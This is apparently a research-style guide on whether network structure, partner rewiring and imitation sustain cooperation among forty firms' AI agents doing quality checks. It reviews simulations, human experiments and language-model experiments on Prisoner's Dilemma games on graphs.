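
Fotouhi and colleagues also calculated the critical ratio for real friendship networks, both whole and split into two groups:

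| Network | People | Separate groups | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade class | 24 | None, none | 41 |
| Fifth-grade class | 22 | None, none | 19 |
| High school | 37 | 10, 18 | 7.9 |
| Karate club | 34 | 14.5, 11.5 | 7.5 |

The whole network did better than its parts in every case, but it was also larger, which helps by itself. In the randomly generated networks, higher modularity went with a lower critical ratio, but the number of links also varied, so some of the benefit may have come from having fewer links. Comparing a deployment graph with shuffled versions of itself avoids both problems.

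#### The size and shape of the groups

Allen and colleagues studied islands, which are groups with full-strength links inside them and weaker links between them. Their analysis suggests that, for a given number of islands, cooperation does best when the islands are of equal size and contact between them is rare. Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, studied games with more than two players and found that when communities were almost isolated, the pattern of links between them no longer affected the outcome.

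Groups built around a single hub need far lower ratios than complete groups. But Fotouhi and colleagues show that the ratio of 2.5 for two large stars with linked hubs rises if one star is larger than the other. With four times as many leaves on one side, the ratio is 3.06, just too high for the careful check.

Adding a second hub to each group does much more harm. If each group has two linked hubs that both deal with every other member, and one link joins a hub in one group to a hub in the other, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 6.5. A backup orchestrator that works with all the same agents as the first could therefore remove the advantage of a hub-based group.

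### What to look for among AI agents

Before looking for communities, the analyst should merge agents that always change together. This might reduce forty agents to four. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for all six connected graphs of four agents with equally strong links, and only the chain could favour cooperation. A large deployment can therefore fail to favour cooperation because it behaves like a very small population.

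In each community that remains, the analyst should look for one local hub that most members deal with and can copy. The hub's current behaviour matters as much as its position, because a careless hub can keep its group careless. The analyst should list each community separately in the results.

The communities should have few links between them, and at least some of those links should connect their hubs. Links between ordinary members can expose careful agents to careless outsiders without giving a careless hub anyone better to copy. Even when the hubs are linked, the owners may have to change a careless hub and several of its members together, as in the example of the five wholesalers.

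Communities limit the spread of carelessness only if copying mostly stays inside them. The analyst should therefore calculate modularity for the replacement graph too, using the groups found in the interaction graph. If owners copy settings from a public leaderboard regardless of group, the replacement graph's modularity will be close to zero, even if the firms rarely trade outside their own group.

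A vendor's update can affect every group at once. Suppose the forty firms form four groups, each with one hub and nine members that deal only with it, and one vendor's model runs only the four hubs. If an update makes the model careless, each hub earns 27 from its nine careful members, while each member loses 1. The members' owners see the hub doing better and copy its behaviour. Once they all have, nobody in the group earns anything from the checks, and no careful agent is left to copy.

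If the hubs ran four different vendors' models, one such update would directly affect only one group. The analyst should therefore simulate an update that changes all agents that run the same model at once.

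## Establish whether links are fixed or can change

The critical ratio is calculated for a graph that stays the same while strategies spread. Cooperation may survive at much lower benefit-to-cost ratios if agents can leave careless partners, but it may fail even on a favourable graph if links change for reasons unrelated to how partners behave.

### Who can change a link

In some deployments a developer writes every contact into the code. In others, agents pick their own partners from an open directory. Many fall in between:

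| Arrangement | Who can change a link | How an agent can leave a careless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired workflow | The developer, in a new version | It can't |
| Allowlist (a list of permitted partners) | The owner | It can't, unless the owner edits the list |
| Allowlist with interchangeable partners | The owner and, in effect, the agent | It sends its work to another partner on the list |
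| Open directory | The agent | It looks up a replacement |

An agent's links in the interaction graph can change even when its allowlist stays the same. For example, a wholesaler's agent might be allowed to contact four carriers and decide each morning which of them gets the work.

An analyst can check the settings to see who could change a link and the logs to see whether anyone did. The logs also allow a comparison of how often links end after careless exchanges and after careful ones. If careless partners lose more links, someone is probably choosing partners by how they behave. If the rates are the same, the changes are random with respect to cooperation. The analyst also needs to know how fast links change compared with strategies.

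### Cutting links to defectors

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents that could change both their strategies and their partners. All agents started with the same number of links, and half of them cooperated. They added up their payoffs and copied neighbours by the Fermi rule. Between these strategy updates, linked pairs reviewed their links. Every agent prefers a cooperating partner, so the result depends on the pair:

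- Two cooperators keep their link.
- If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The Fermi formula gives the cooperator's chance of getting its way, which is higher the more it earns compared with the defector. If it succeeds, it links to a random neighbour of the defector instead.
- If both defect, the link always moves. The same formula decides which of them keeps its end of the link and gets a neighbour of the other as its new partner.

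The ratio W is the average number of link reviews per strategy update. In the hardest game, with b/c = 2 and 30 links per agent, cooperation died out when W was low and took over completely when W was above about 4. On a fixed graph with that many links, b/c would have to exceed 30 under the simple rule.

A ratio of 4 is a modest requirement. In the time an average agent updated its strategy once, agents made about 4,000 reviews, enough to cover roughly a quarter of the network's 15,000 links. Cooperators also didn't have to win most reviews. If half of everyone's neighbours cooperate, a defector with 30 links earns 30 and a cooperator earns 0, but payoffs had so little influence in these simulations that the cooperator would still manage to leave the defector 46% of the time.

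The critical W rose with the number of links per agent and with the influence of payoffs. Santos and colleagues confirmed their results only for populations above 500, so a W of 4 is not a target for forty firms. With four partners each and b/c = 3, the firms might need a lower W, unless their owners respond strongly to differences in earnings.

#### Hubs that cooperation creates

Rewiring also left some agents with more links than others. Agents want to keep cooperators as partners and leave defectors when they can, so links gradually collect around cooperators. The largest hubs appeared when W was close to its critical value, because the few surviving cooperators attracted links from many agents. At lower values, cooperators died out before gathering many links, and at higher values, so many agents cooperated that they had to compete for links.

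In the 2005 simulations, the hubs existed from the start and helped cooperation spread. Here, cooperators became hubs, which made it easier for others to copy them. So if links in a deployment can change, logs showing that the hubs are careful agents are weak evidence that having hubs made the agents careful.

How far agents can search for partners can also matter. *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* reports that cooperators grew into hubs when agents could search the whole population. When agents could search only nearby, none could have more than 24 partners, and cooperation did poorly in the long run. A directory that covers only one platform or region could limit careful agents in a similar way.

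#### When links change very fast

If links change much faster than strategies, agents are in effect playing a different game. Perc and Szolnoki describe a 2006 model by Pacheco and colleagues in which how long a link lasts depends on the strategies of the two agents it connects. Suppose two careful agents are always linked, but a careful and a careless agent are linked only half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, a careful agent still earns 2 from a careful partner, while a careless agent earns an average of 1.5 from one instead of 3. Being careful is now the better response to a careful partner, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. Careful agents earn more than careless ones when more than half the population is careful. If mixed pairs are linked only a quarter of the time, that threshold falls to one sixth.

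But cutting links to defectors doesn't necessarily make them cooperate. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018) studies a model in which a cooperator drops a defecting neighbour and links to a random agent elsewhere. Each run ends when the network has split into cooperators and defectors with no links between them. Perc and Szolnoki report that this model favours cooperation most when agents switch partners at an intermediate speed. Very fast switching probably separates the two groups before many defectors can copy a successful cooperator. Santos and colleagues prevented such a split by requiring the network to stay connected.

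If the forty firms split this way, the careful firms would be safe, but the careless ones would stay careless with one another.

### Links that change at random

Links can also change for reasons unrelated to a partner's behaviour, such as when a supplier closes, a contract ends, or a scheduling program sends each task to whichever agent is free.

*Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011) simulated such changes on Barabási–Albert networks of 2,000 agents with about eight links each. Agents added up their payoffs and used proportional imitation. The table shows the average share of cooperators across Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0. Many of these games strongly favor defection, so cooperation was low even on fixed networks.

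| What changed | Links fixed | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Barabási–Albert network replaced the old one | 13.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Two random links swapped ends | 13.1% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| One link moved, usually to a well-connected agent | 7.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% |

When the whole network is replaced, "slow" means every ten rounds and "fast" means every round. For single changes, "slow" means one change per ten strategy updates and "fast" means one per update. The fixed network in the last row has less cooperation because the researchers had already rewired it for a fair comparison.

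Even the slow swaps more than halved cooperation. They moved about 400 of the 8,000 links, or 5%, in the time an average agent took to update its strategy once. For the forty firms, the same rate would move 4 of their 80 links each time a typical firm changed its agent's settings.

Antonioni and Tomassini attribute part of the loss of cooperation from swapping to the gradual disappearance of links between hubs. Something else must also have contributed, because cooperation fell even further when each replacement was a whole Barabási–Albert network with its hubs still connected. Agents also lost the neighbours they had influenced.

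#### Why choice matters

Let q_C be the share of a cooperator's partners that cooperate, and q_D the same share for a defector. Per link, the cooperator earns b·q_C − c and the defector earns b·q_D, so the cooperator earns more if

q_C − q_D > c/b.

The careful check requires the difference between the shares to exceed one third. In a large well-mixed population, the difference is zero. On a fixed graph, copying increases the difference because neighbours come to share strategies. Random changes to the links reduce it by replacing those neighbours with average members of the population. Partner choice increases it because cooperators keep their links to one another and drop their links to defectors.

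In the earlier example of two linked hubs, random changes to the links help the defecting hub. After the leaves copied their hubs, the cooperating hub earned 20 and the defecting hub earned 1.5. If chance then replaces half of each hub's leaves with other agents, half of whom cooperate, the cooperating hub earns 15 and the defecting hub earns 9. The defecting hub earns more because its leaves had all become defectors, and some of the new ones are cooperators it can exploit.

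How much links change may matter less than who decides on the changes. In Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations, cooperation almost vanished when single links moved quickly, with about a quarter of all links moving in the time the average agent updated its strategy once. In Santos and colleagues' model, agents reviewed a similar share of links at the critical value of W, above which cooperation took over. The comparison is rough because the studies used different numbers of links per agent and different copying rules.

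#### Random changes that help

Changes that agents don't control can also increase cooperation. *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks* (2016) found more cooperation on changing networks than on static ones, except when the network changed about as fast as strategies. At some speeds of change, cooperation was higher even when each snapshot of the network had very few links, which gives cooperators little support. *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions* (2013) also found that the level of cooperation depended crucially on how fast the network changed.

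Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, showed mathematically that switching among networks can favour cooperation even if each network would inhibit it when fixed. According to *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023), changing networks can favour cooperation more when their degrees are unequal than when they are equal. Switching suppliers each season therefore doesn't necessarily threaten cooperation. Frequent random reassignment is more worrying, especially if the analyst expects hubs to sustain cooperation.

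### People who could choose their partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested whether people use partner choice this way. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Groups averaged 20 people and started with a fifth of all possible links, so each person initially had about four partners. Cooperators gave up 50 points per partner to give each partner 100, so b/c = 2. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

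In one condition the links were fixed. In the others, the experimenters picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that person make or break the link. Cooperation declined when links were fixed and when 10% of pairs could change, but it stayed high when 30% could. People tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so those who cooperated got better partners.

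In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues found stable cooperation on fixed networks when b/c was above the number of partners. The decline on fixed links occurred with b/c below that number, so it doesn't mean that people always need to be able to leave their partners to cooperate.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) found no threshold in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, although the difference between 10% and 30% suggests one. Their 24 players could cut links without consent and propose links to particular people, who could refuse. Cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% over most of the 12 rounds when players could make changes every round or every three rounds. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. Cooperation collapsed near the end, as on fixed networks. Choosing a particular partner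 probably raises cooperation more than deciding about a randomly offered one.

Cooperators rarely punished defectors by cutting links to them. Only 10% of all link changes were cuts, and when players could make changes every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors. This was because a cooperator gained 4 points per round from a new cooperating partner but lost only 1 by keeping a defector. When Wang and colleagues raised the loss from being exploited to 5 points and made each player lose 1 point for mutual defection, cooperators did cut links to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

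The careful check resembles the original version of this game. Adding a careful partner gains an agent 40 cents per exchange, and dropping a careless one saves it 20 cents. An agent that can make only one change would therefore add a careful partner rather than drop a careless one, so careless agents might keep their links for a long time.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports experiments with 1,529 people in 90 networks. Cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people chose to have many partners, even if some were defectors.

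Even random recommendations about links can help sustain cooperation somewhat. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation began at 69.5% on average and fell to 42.8% by the end on fixed networks, but only to 57.0% when people received random recommendations. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid and found no noticeable gain in cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed briefly, then broke up as those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. A player who moves on a grid can lose good neighbours along with bad ones, whereas cutting a link removes only one neighbour.

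This depends on people knowing whom to avoid. Wang and colleagues' players could see everyone's choices from up to five past rounds. Firms may have only their own records, but those could be enough. Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of 30 to 200 agents in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*. Agents with too many partners could cut links, preferably to those that had defected against them most often. Groups did best when agents cooperated at first and then responded to each partner's record.

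But those agents always saw what a partner had done. Owners who notice only the rare faulty deliveries would take a long time to tell a careless partner from a careful one, so spot checks would help partner choice as well as reciprocity.

### Learning agents that rewire

*Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) simulated 50,000 agents with about four links each on networks with hubs. The agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to decide how to treat each neighbour. At regular intervals, an agent that had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could also choose to cut that link. If it did, it looked for a new partner whose behaviour matched its own usual behaviour, so mostly cooperative agents sought one another.

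Agents received 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 + D for defecting against a cooperator, and −D for cooperating with a defector. When agents could rewire every round, over 90% of actions were cooperative for most values of D up to about 0.18. Cooperation dropped sharply when they could rewire only every 100 rounds. It partly recovered when they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, but only when D was small. Reciprocity may partly explain this recovery, since agents could learn a separate response to each long-standing partner.

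Perc and Szolnoki warn that more cooperation is unsurprising in a model that makes cooperators seek cooperators and defectors seek defectors. This criticism applies to the main version of Weng and Lee's model. However, Weng and Lee also tested agents that learned when to cut a link but chose the new partner at random. At D = 0.18, cooperation stayed high at most rewiring intervals but dipped at 100 rounds. Choosing which links to cut can therefore help even when new partners are chosen at random.

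These games were all milder than the game in the careful check. D = 0.18 corresponds to a b/c of about 6.6, and D = 0.3, the harshest game tested, corresponds to about 4.3. A b/c of 3 would correspond to D = 0.5.

### Language models that rewire

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, had eight language-model agents play 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1. In every round it either paid 5 cents per neighbour, so that each neighbour received 10, or paid nothing. The experimenters then offered it a randomly chosen neighbour to keep or drop, or a non-neighbour to add or skip. In the mixed groups, each of four small open models ran two agents:

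| Starting network | Average links at the start | Overall cooperation | Lowest model (Phi3) | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.25 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Barabási–Albert | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Random | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure for its higher cooperation, but the networks also had very different numbers of links. An agent in a group of eight can have at most seven partners, so the small-world network was nearly complete. Cooperation rose as the number of starting links fell, so the number of links, the network's structure, or both could explain the difference.

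The budget rule adds to the problem because an agent without enough budget left to cooperate must defect. A cooperator that gets no help in return can keep cooperating for only three rounds if it has six partners, but for ten if it has two. The rule may therefore have forced some of the defection in the denser network.

Eight agents are too few to represent a hub network. A Barabási–Albert network needs many agents with few links around its hubs, but here the average agent started with links to half of the others. The links then changed in every round, so the starting shape didn't last. By the final round, the network that started as Barabási–Albert averaged 5.75 links per agent, and the one that started as random averaged 5.

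The choice of model affected cooperation far more than the starting network did. Overall cooperation differed by 0.10 between networks, but by at least 0.63 between Phi3 and Mistral on each network. Instructions also had a larger effect than the starting network. Cooperation was 0.65 with a neutral prompt, 0.93 with a prompt to maximise society's wealth, and 0.89 with a prompt to maximise the agent's own wealth.

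The experiment had no condition with fixed links, so it can't show whether rewiring helped. A better test would use many more agents, give every starting network the same number of links, and run each network separately with fixed links, links that change at random, and links the agents control.

### What a fixed graph gives up and keeps

On a fixed graph, a careful agent can't leave a careless partner. In the shipping example, it loses 20 cents on every exchange until one of them changes strategy. If it keeps records, it can become careless with that partner alone. Otherwise its only defence is to become careless with everyone, which also hurts its careful partners. Wang and colleagues saw defection spread this way even among people who could leave. When cooperators met a few defectors late in the game, they defected instead of cutting the links.

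However, a fixed graph keeps the same neighbours together long enough for clusters, lasting hubs and reciprocity to develop. A network whose leading accounts change from day to day, like Moltbook's, has much less of this stability.

If the forty firms enter one another's addresses directly and seldom change them, the critical ratio of 4.75 for four partners each remains a reasonable guide under death-birth updating, and the ratio for the careful check is below it. Owners could approve several carriers for the same job and let agents move work away from careless ones. This would help only if the agents can detect carelessness and another carrier has room for the work. A wholesaler that is the only source of an ingredient can be careless without losing any links.

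## Compare the prediction with experiments on people

Agents in the simulations are programmed to copy successful neighbours, whereas people and language models choose for themselves whether to copy, retaliate against or ignore their neighbours. Experiments with people on fixed networks therefore show whether a network still has its predicted effect when nobody imposes the update rule.

### Hubs made almost no difference

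*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test. In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 at 42 Spanish schools played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma online at the same time. The researchers placed 625 students on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network whose degrees followed a power law from 2 to 16. The temptation payoff T was about 1.43, and each student played the same action against all their neighbours in a given round.

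After 51 rounds, the same students played another 59 in which their neighbours changed every round but the number of neighbours stayed the same. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues give the average share of cooperative choices:

| | Lattice | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Same neighbours throughout | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| New neighbours every round | 29.2% | 32.2% |

In the 2005 simulations, regular graphs lost cooperation at such a value of T, while networks with hubs kept most of it. Among the students, cooperation was only 3.7 percentage points higher on the network with hubs than on the lattice. The difference was still 3.0 points when neighbours kept changing, so lasting links around hubs added about 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

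Fixed links did little to increase cooperation on either network. With fixed links, cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and settled near 30%. With changing neighbours, it was close to 30% from the start. The averages in the table exaggerate the benefit of fixed links because they include the early rounds and because the students always played the fixed version first.

The hubs were much smaller than those in the large simulations, and there were too few of them to measure their behaviour precisely. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with degree. The screen also showed each neighbour's earnings divided by that neighbour's number of links, so students could not see that a hub earned more in total. In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, cooperation practically died out above T = 1.2 when agents compared averages. The experiment is therefore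 good evidence that hubs don't help cooperation when players see average earnings, but weaker evidence about what happens when they see totals. The forty firms would probably compare averages too.

Seeing totals might not have changed much, however, because the differences in earnings that students did see failed to predict their next move.

### What people did instead of copying the best earner

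In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues stayed as close as possible to Nowak and May's lattice. They put 169 students on a lattice with eight neighbours each. In their simulations of the same lattice with agents that copied the best earner, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%. Among the students, cooperation settled near 20%, whether their neighbours were fixed or changing.

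More than 70% of the students' choices matched the last action of their best-earning neighbour. This does not by itself show imitation, because with only two possible actions many matches happen by chance. Grujić and colleagues moved the players to random positions on the lattice, kept each player's sequence of actions, and found about as many matches. In a questionnaire afterwards, no student claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

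Most students instead followed a pattern that the researchers call moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and were slightly less likely to when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 students fitted this pattern, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. When neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. This suggests that on the fixed lattice they had been rewarding particular partners.

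*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* had already used these observations to predict the result of the large Spanish experiment. In that 2012 model, a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators produced the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. A hub's high earnings don't lead its neighbours to copy it if they consider only what others did.

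Researchers disagree about why people behave this way. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Spanish data with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways behaviour might change and found that only reinforcement learning produced stable moody conditional cooperation. If the reinforcement learning explanation is right, people behave more like agents retrained on their own results than like owners who copy a partner's settings.

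#### How much people imitate

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured imitation among 400 students playing in groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours and b/c was 3, as in the careful check among the forty firms. At first, 38% of choices were inconsistent with copying the best earner, and this share shrank by about 4% of its value each round.

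Students were more likely to switch strategy when a neighbour using the other strategy had earned more than they had, roughly as the Fermi rule describes. The effect was strong enough that Traulsen and colleagues doubt whether results for weak selection always apply to people.

Students also switched strategies when they had no neighbour to copy. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected 28% of the time, though in only 45 cases. Defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated 25% of the time, based on 1,400 cases. Such switches break up clusters of cooperators from the inside. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with changing ones, then declined similarly in both.

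The experiment lasted only 25 rounds, so *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) limits the conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. But the two longer Spanish experiments also showed no lasting benefit from fixed neighbours.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalyses the data and finds less imitation. The best-earning neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected appeared to be imitating. After allowing for this, imitation was only slightly more common than expected by chance. The paper also simulates three rules fitted to the students' choices: copying the best with random switches, the Fermi rule with random switches, and moody conditional cooperation. A lattice gave cooperation no advantage under any of them, even in much larger populations.

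A more direct test is to hide the earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, showed 80 people their neighbours' actions and earnings, and showed another 64 only the actions. Cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% in both conditions. But people who could see that a neighbour had earned much more were more likely to switch to that neighbour's action. This usually meant switching to defection, because defectors earned more.

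People therefore copy success to some extent when they can see it, but this helps cooperation only if cooperators are the ones succeeding. If the forty firms published their agents' earnings while careless agents were earning more than careful ones, carelessness could spread faster.

### When fixed links did help

In their 2014 experiments, Rand and colleagues chose payoffs to test the rule that b/c must exceed k, the number of neighbours. They arranged people in rings and linked each person to the nearest two, four or six others. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60. After every round, players saw each neighbour's choice and total earnings.

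In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed. When players changed places every round, it declined and was significantly lower in the second half.

The second experiment tested all nine combinations of b/c and k over 15 rounds, with 1,163 people playing online in groups of about 24. b/c exceeded k, the number of neighbours, in three of the combinations (b/c of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and b/c of 6 with four). Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game across these three and kept falling across the other six. In the final round, cooperation did not differ significantly between groups where b/c equalled k and groups where it was lower.

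Two comparisons suggest that the network was responsible. Cooperation declined in the three favourable combinations when players changed places every round. The advantage of having b/c above k remained after the researchers controlled for b/c itself, so generous payoffs alone don't explain it.

As the theory predicts, cooperators clustered together when b/c exceeded k. They came to have a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. When b/c was k or lower, no such clusters formed and defectors continued to earn more. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated also defected less often when b/c exceeded k (5.1% of the time) than when it did not (14.1%). Jordan and colleagues similarly found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when links were relatively fixed.

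### Why the results differ

Most earlier experiments did not meet the condition that Rand and colleagues tested. The exact formula for regular graphs requires a b/c ratio even higher than k in small groups. The table applies this formula to the main experiments. For the weak game, the b/c column gives 5.67, the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues use.

| Experiment | People per network | Partners | b/c | b/c required | Cooperation with fixed links |
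|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined as with changing neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Settled near 20% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | Settled near 30% |

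Grujić and Lenaerts designed their game to satisfy the simple rule, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and four partners per player. When cooperation fell anyway, they suggested the rule might need revision, although they also cited a 2018 experiment by Li, Jusup and colleagues as confirming it. Their result doesn't contradict the exact theory, which requires a ratio of 7 for a group of 16 with four partners each.

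The large Spanish lattice is the real exception, because cooperation fell there even though it comfortably met the requirement. Rand and colleagues note that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and suggest that the teenagers may have experimented more than the older players in their own study. Such spontaneous switching raises the required ratio, and Rand and colleagues calculate that their 5.1% rate raises it from 4 to 4.99 for players with four partners. A somewhat higher rate could push it above 5.67, but this explanation remains a guess unless someone compares the rates in the two experiments.

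The information shown to players can't explain the difference between these two experiments, because both groups saw their neighbours' earnings, and dividing earnings by the number of links makes no difference on a lattice where everyone has four. This information may matter in other experiments. Rand and colleagues list several earlier ones that hid neighbours' earnings, which would prevent people from copying successful neighbours. In another experiment, by Kirchkamp and Nagel, b/c was 5 with four neighbours, but players had to work out the payoffs for themselves and so had good reason to try different choices.

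#### Copying or reciprocity

The theory assumes that people copy successful neighbours, but the evidence for that is weak, and they may not do so even where the rule predicts the outcome correctly. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews four fixed-network experiments with at least 100 people each. It concludes that a threshold near the average number of neighbours "essentially works", but that people cooperate because their neighbours reciprocate.

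Rand and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that repeated meetings can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also declined among fixed neighbours when b/c was too low. But reciprocity could depend on the number of neighbours. These players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so a player who punished one defector also punished up to three cooperators if they had four neighbours, but at most one if they had two.

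Another possible explanation, from Rand and colleagues, is that people keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. When b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to repay a cooperator's costs. The Spanish results are evidence against this as a general explanation, because most students stopped cooperating even though a cooperator in the weak game never earns less than zero.

For the forty firms, with four partners each and b/c = 3, the experiments on people give no reason to expect that the network alone will sustain careful checking. Cutting each firm to two partners might not be enough either. Rand and colleagues calculate that cooperation with two partners requires b/c = 3.35 if people switch spontaneously 5.1% of the time, and owners trying out new settings could easily switch that often.

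The comparison may underestimate cooperation among agents that keep records, because those agents can treat each partner differently and none of these players could. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* proposes an experiment closer to the agents' situation, in which people could temporarily stop playing with particular neighbours. This experiment would help distinguish players who defect to protect themselves from those who would defect anyway.

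## Test the AI agents themselves on the graph

Language models may not copy successful neighbours as simulated agents do, or respond to them as people did. Researchers have tested language models on fixed networks in only a few experiments. An analyst can use the results to form initial expectations and the gaps in them to design a better test.

### Language models in the students' places

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the large Spanish experiment with a language model at every node. They kept the two networks, the payoffs and the order in which the students' neighbours had changed. Each agent read its neighbours' last choices and their earnings, adjusted for the number of links as before. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own earnings, and called the two actions green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

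Nine open models first played on the lattice, and their cooperation differed widely. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Two of the nine were versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training, and they cooperated at different levels from the originals. A change of model, or of its training, was therefore enough to change the outcome on the same graph with the same payoffs. For the other conditions the researchers mainly used the model closest to the students, a version of Llama 4:

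| Llama 4 | Lattice | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Same neighbours throughout | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| New neighbours every round | 23.8% | 36.1% |

With fixed links, cooperation was only 2.3 percentage points higher on the network with hubs than on the lattice. Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation by 5.3 points on the lattice but lowered it by 4.7 points on the network with hubs. Based on the 2005 simulations, we would expect the larger gain on the network with hubs. The researchers repeated the two fixed-link conditions 20 times but not the other two, so these differences could be chance, though we see no advantage from lasting hubs for these agents.

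Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the students, but the agents made their choices differently. After cooperating, Llama 4 agents usually responded to the number of cooperative neighbours in the same direction as the students, but more strongly. On the lattice, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, lattice agents responded in the opposite direction from the students. When the researchers replaced 90% of the agents with players that tossed a coin, the difference after cooperation fell to less than 4 points, so coin tosses matched that part of the students' behaviour better than Llama 4 did.

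On the lattice, the agents hardly had lasting strategies. They repeated their previous action 57.9% of the time, compared with 64.0% for students and 58.7% expected from choosing at random with a 29.1% chance of cooperating. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 6.9 points among the agents and 17.0 among the students. The same random choices over 51 rounds would give about 6.4. An agent that switches actions in about four rounds out of ten can't protect its neighbours in a cluster for long.

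The prompt also told agents that their neighbours were human, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say affected behaviour substantially. The forty firms' agents would usually know they were dealing with other agents, so their level of cooperation could be quite different.

### Personalities on a graph

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) found a much larger effect of hubs, but only after changing how the hubs behaved. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, ran all 50 agents in the main experiments. Each agent's prompt gave it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, with a short list of traits. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

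An agent chose separately for each neighbour whether to cooperate or defect. Before choosing, it read the record of its earlier rounds with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of all its own neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. Links and personalities never changed, and agents didn't copy one another's prompts.

Qiu measured cooperation as the share of links on which both agents cooperated. Here are the averages over 20 rounds for three random seeds, which changed the graphs and the assignment of personalities:

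| Network | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four links each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Scale-free, baseline for the hub test | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Scale-free, cooperative hubs | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Scale-free, selfish hubs | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% |

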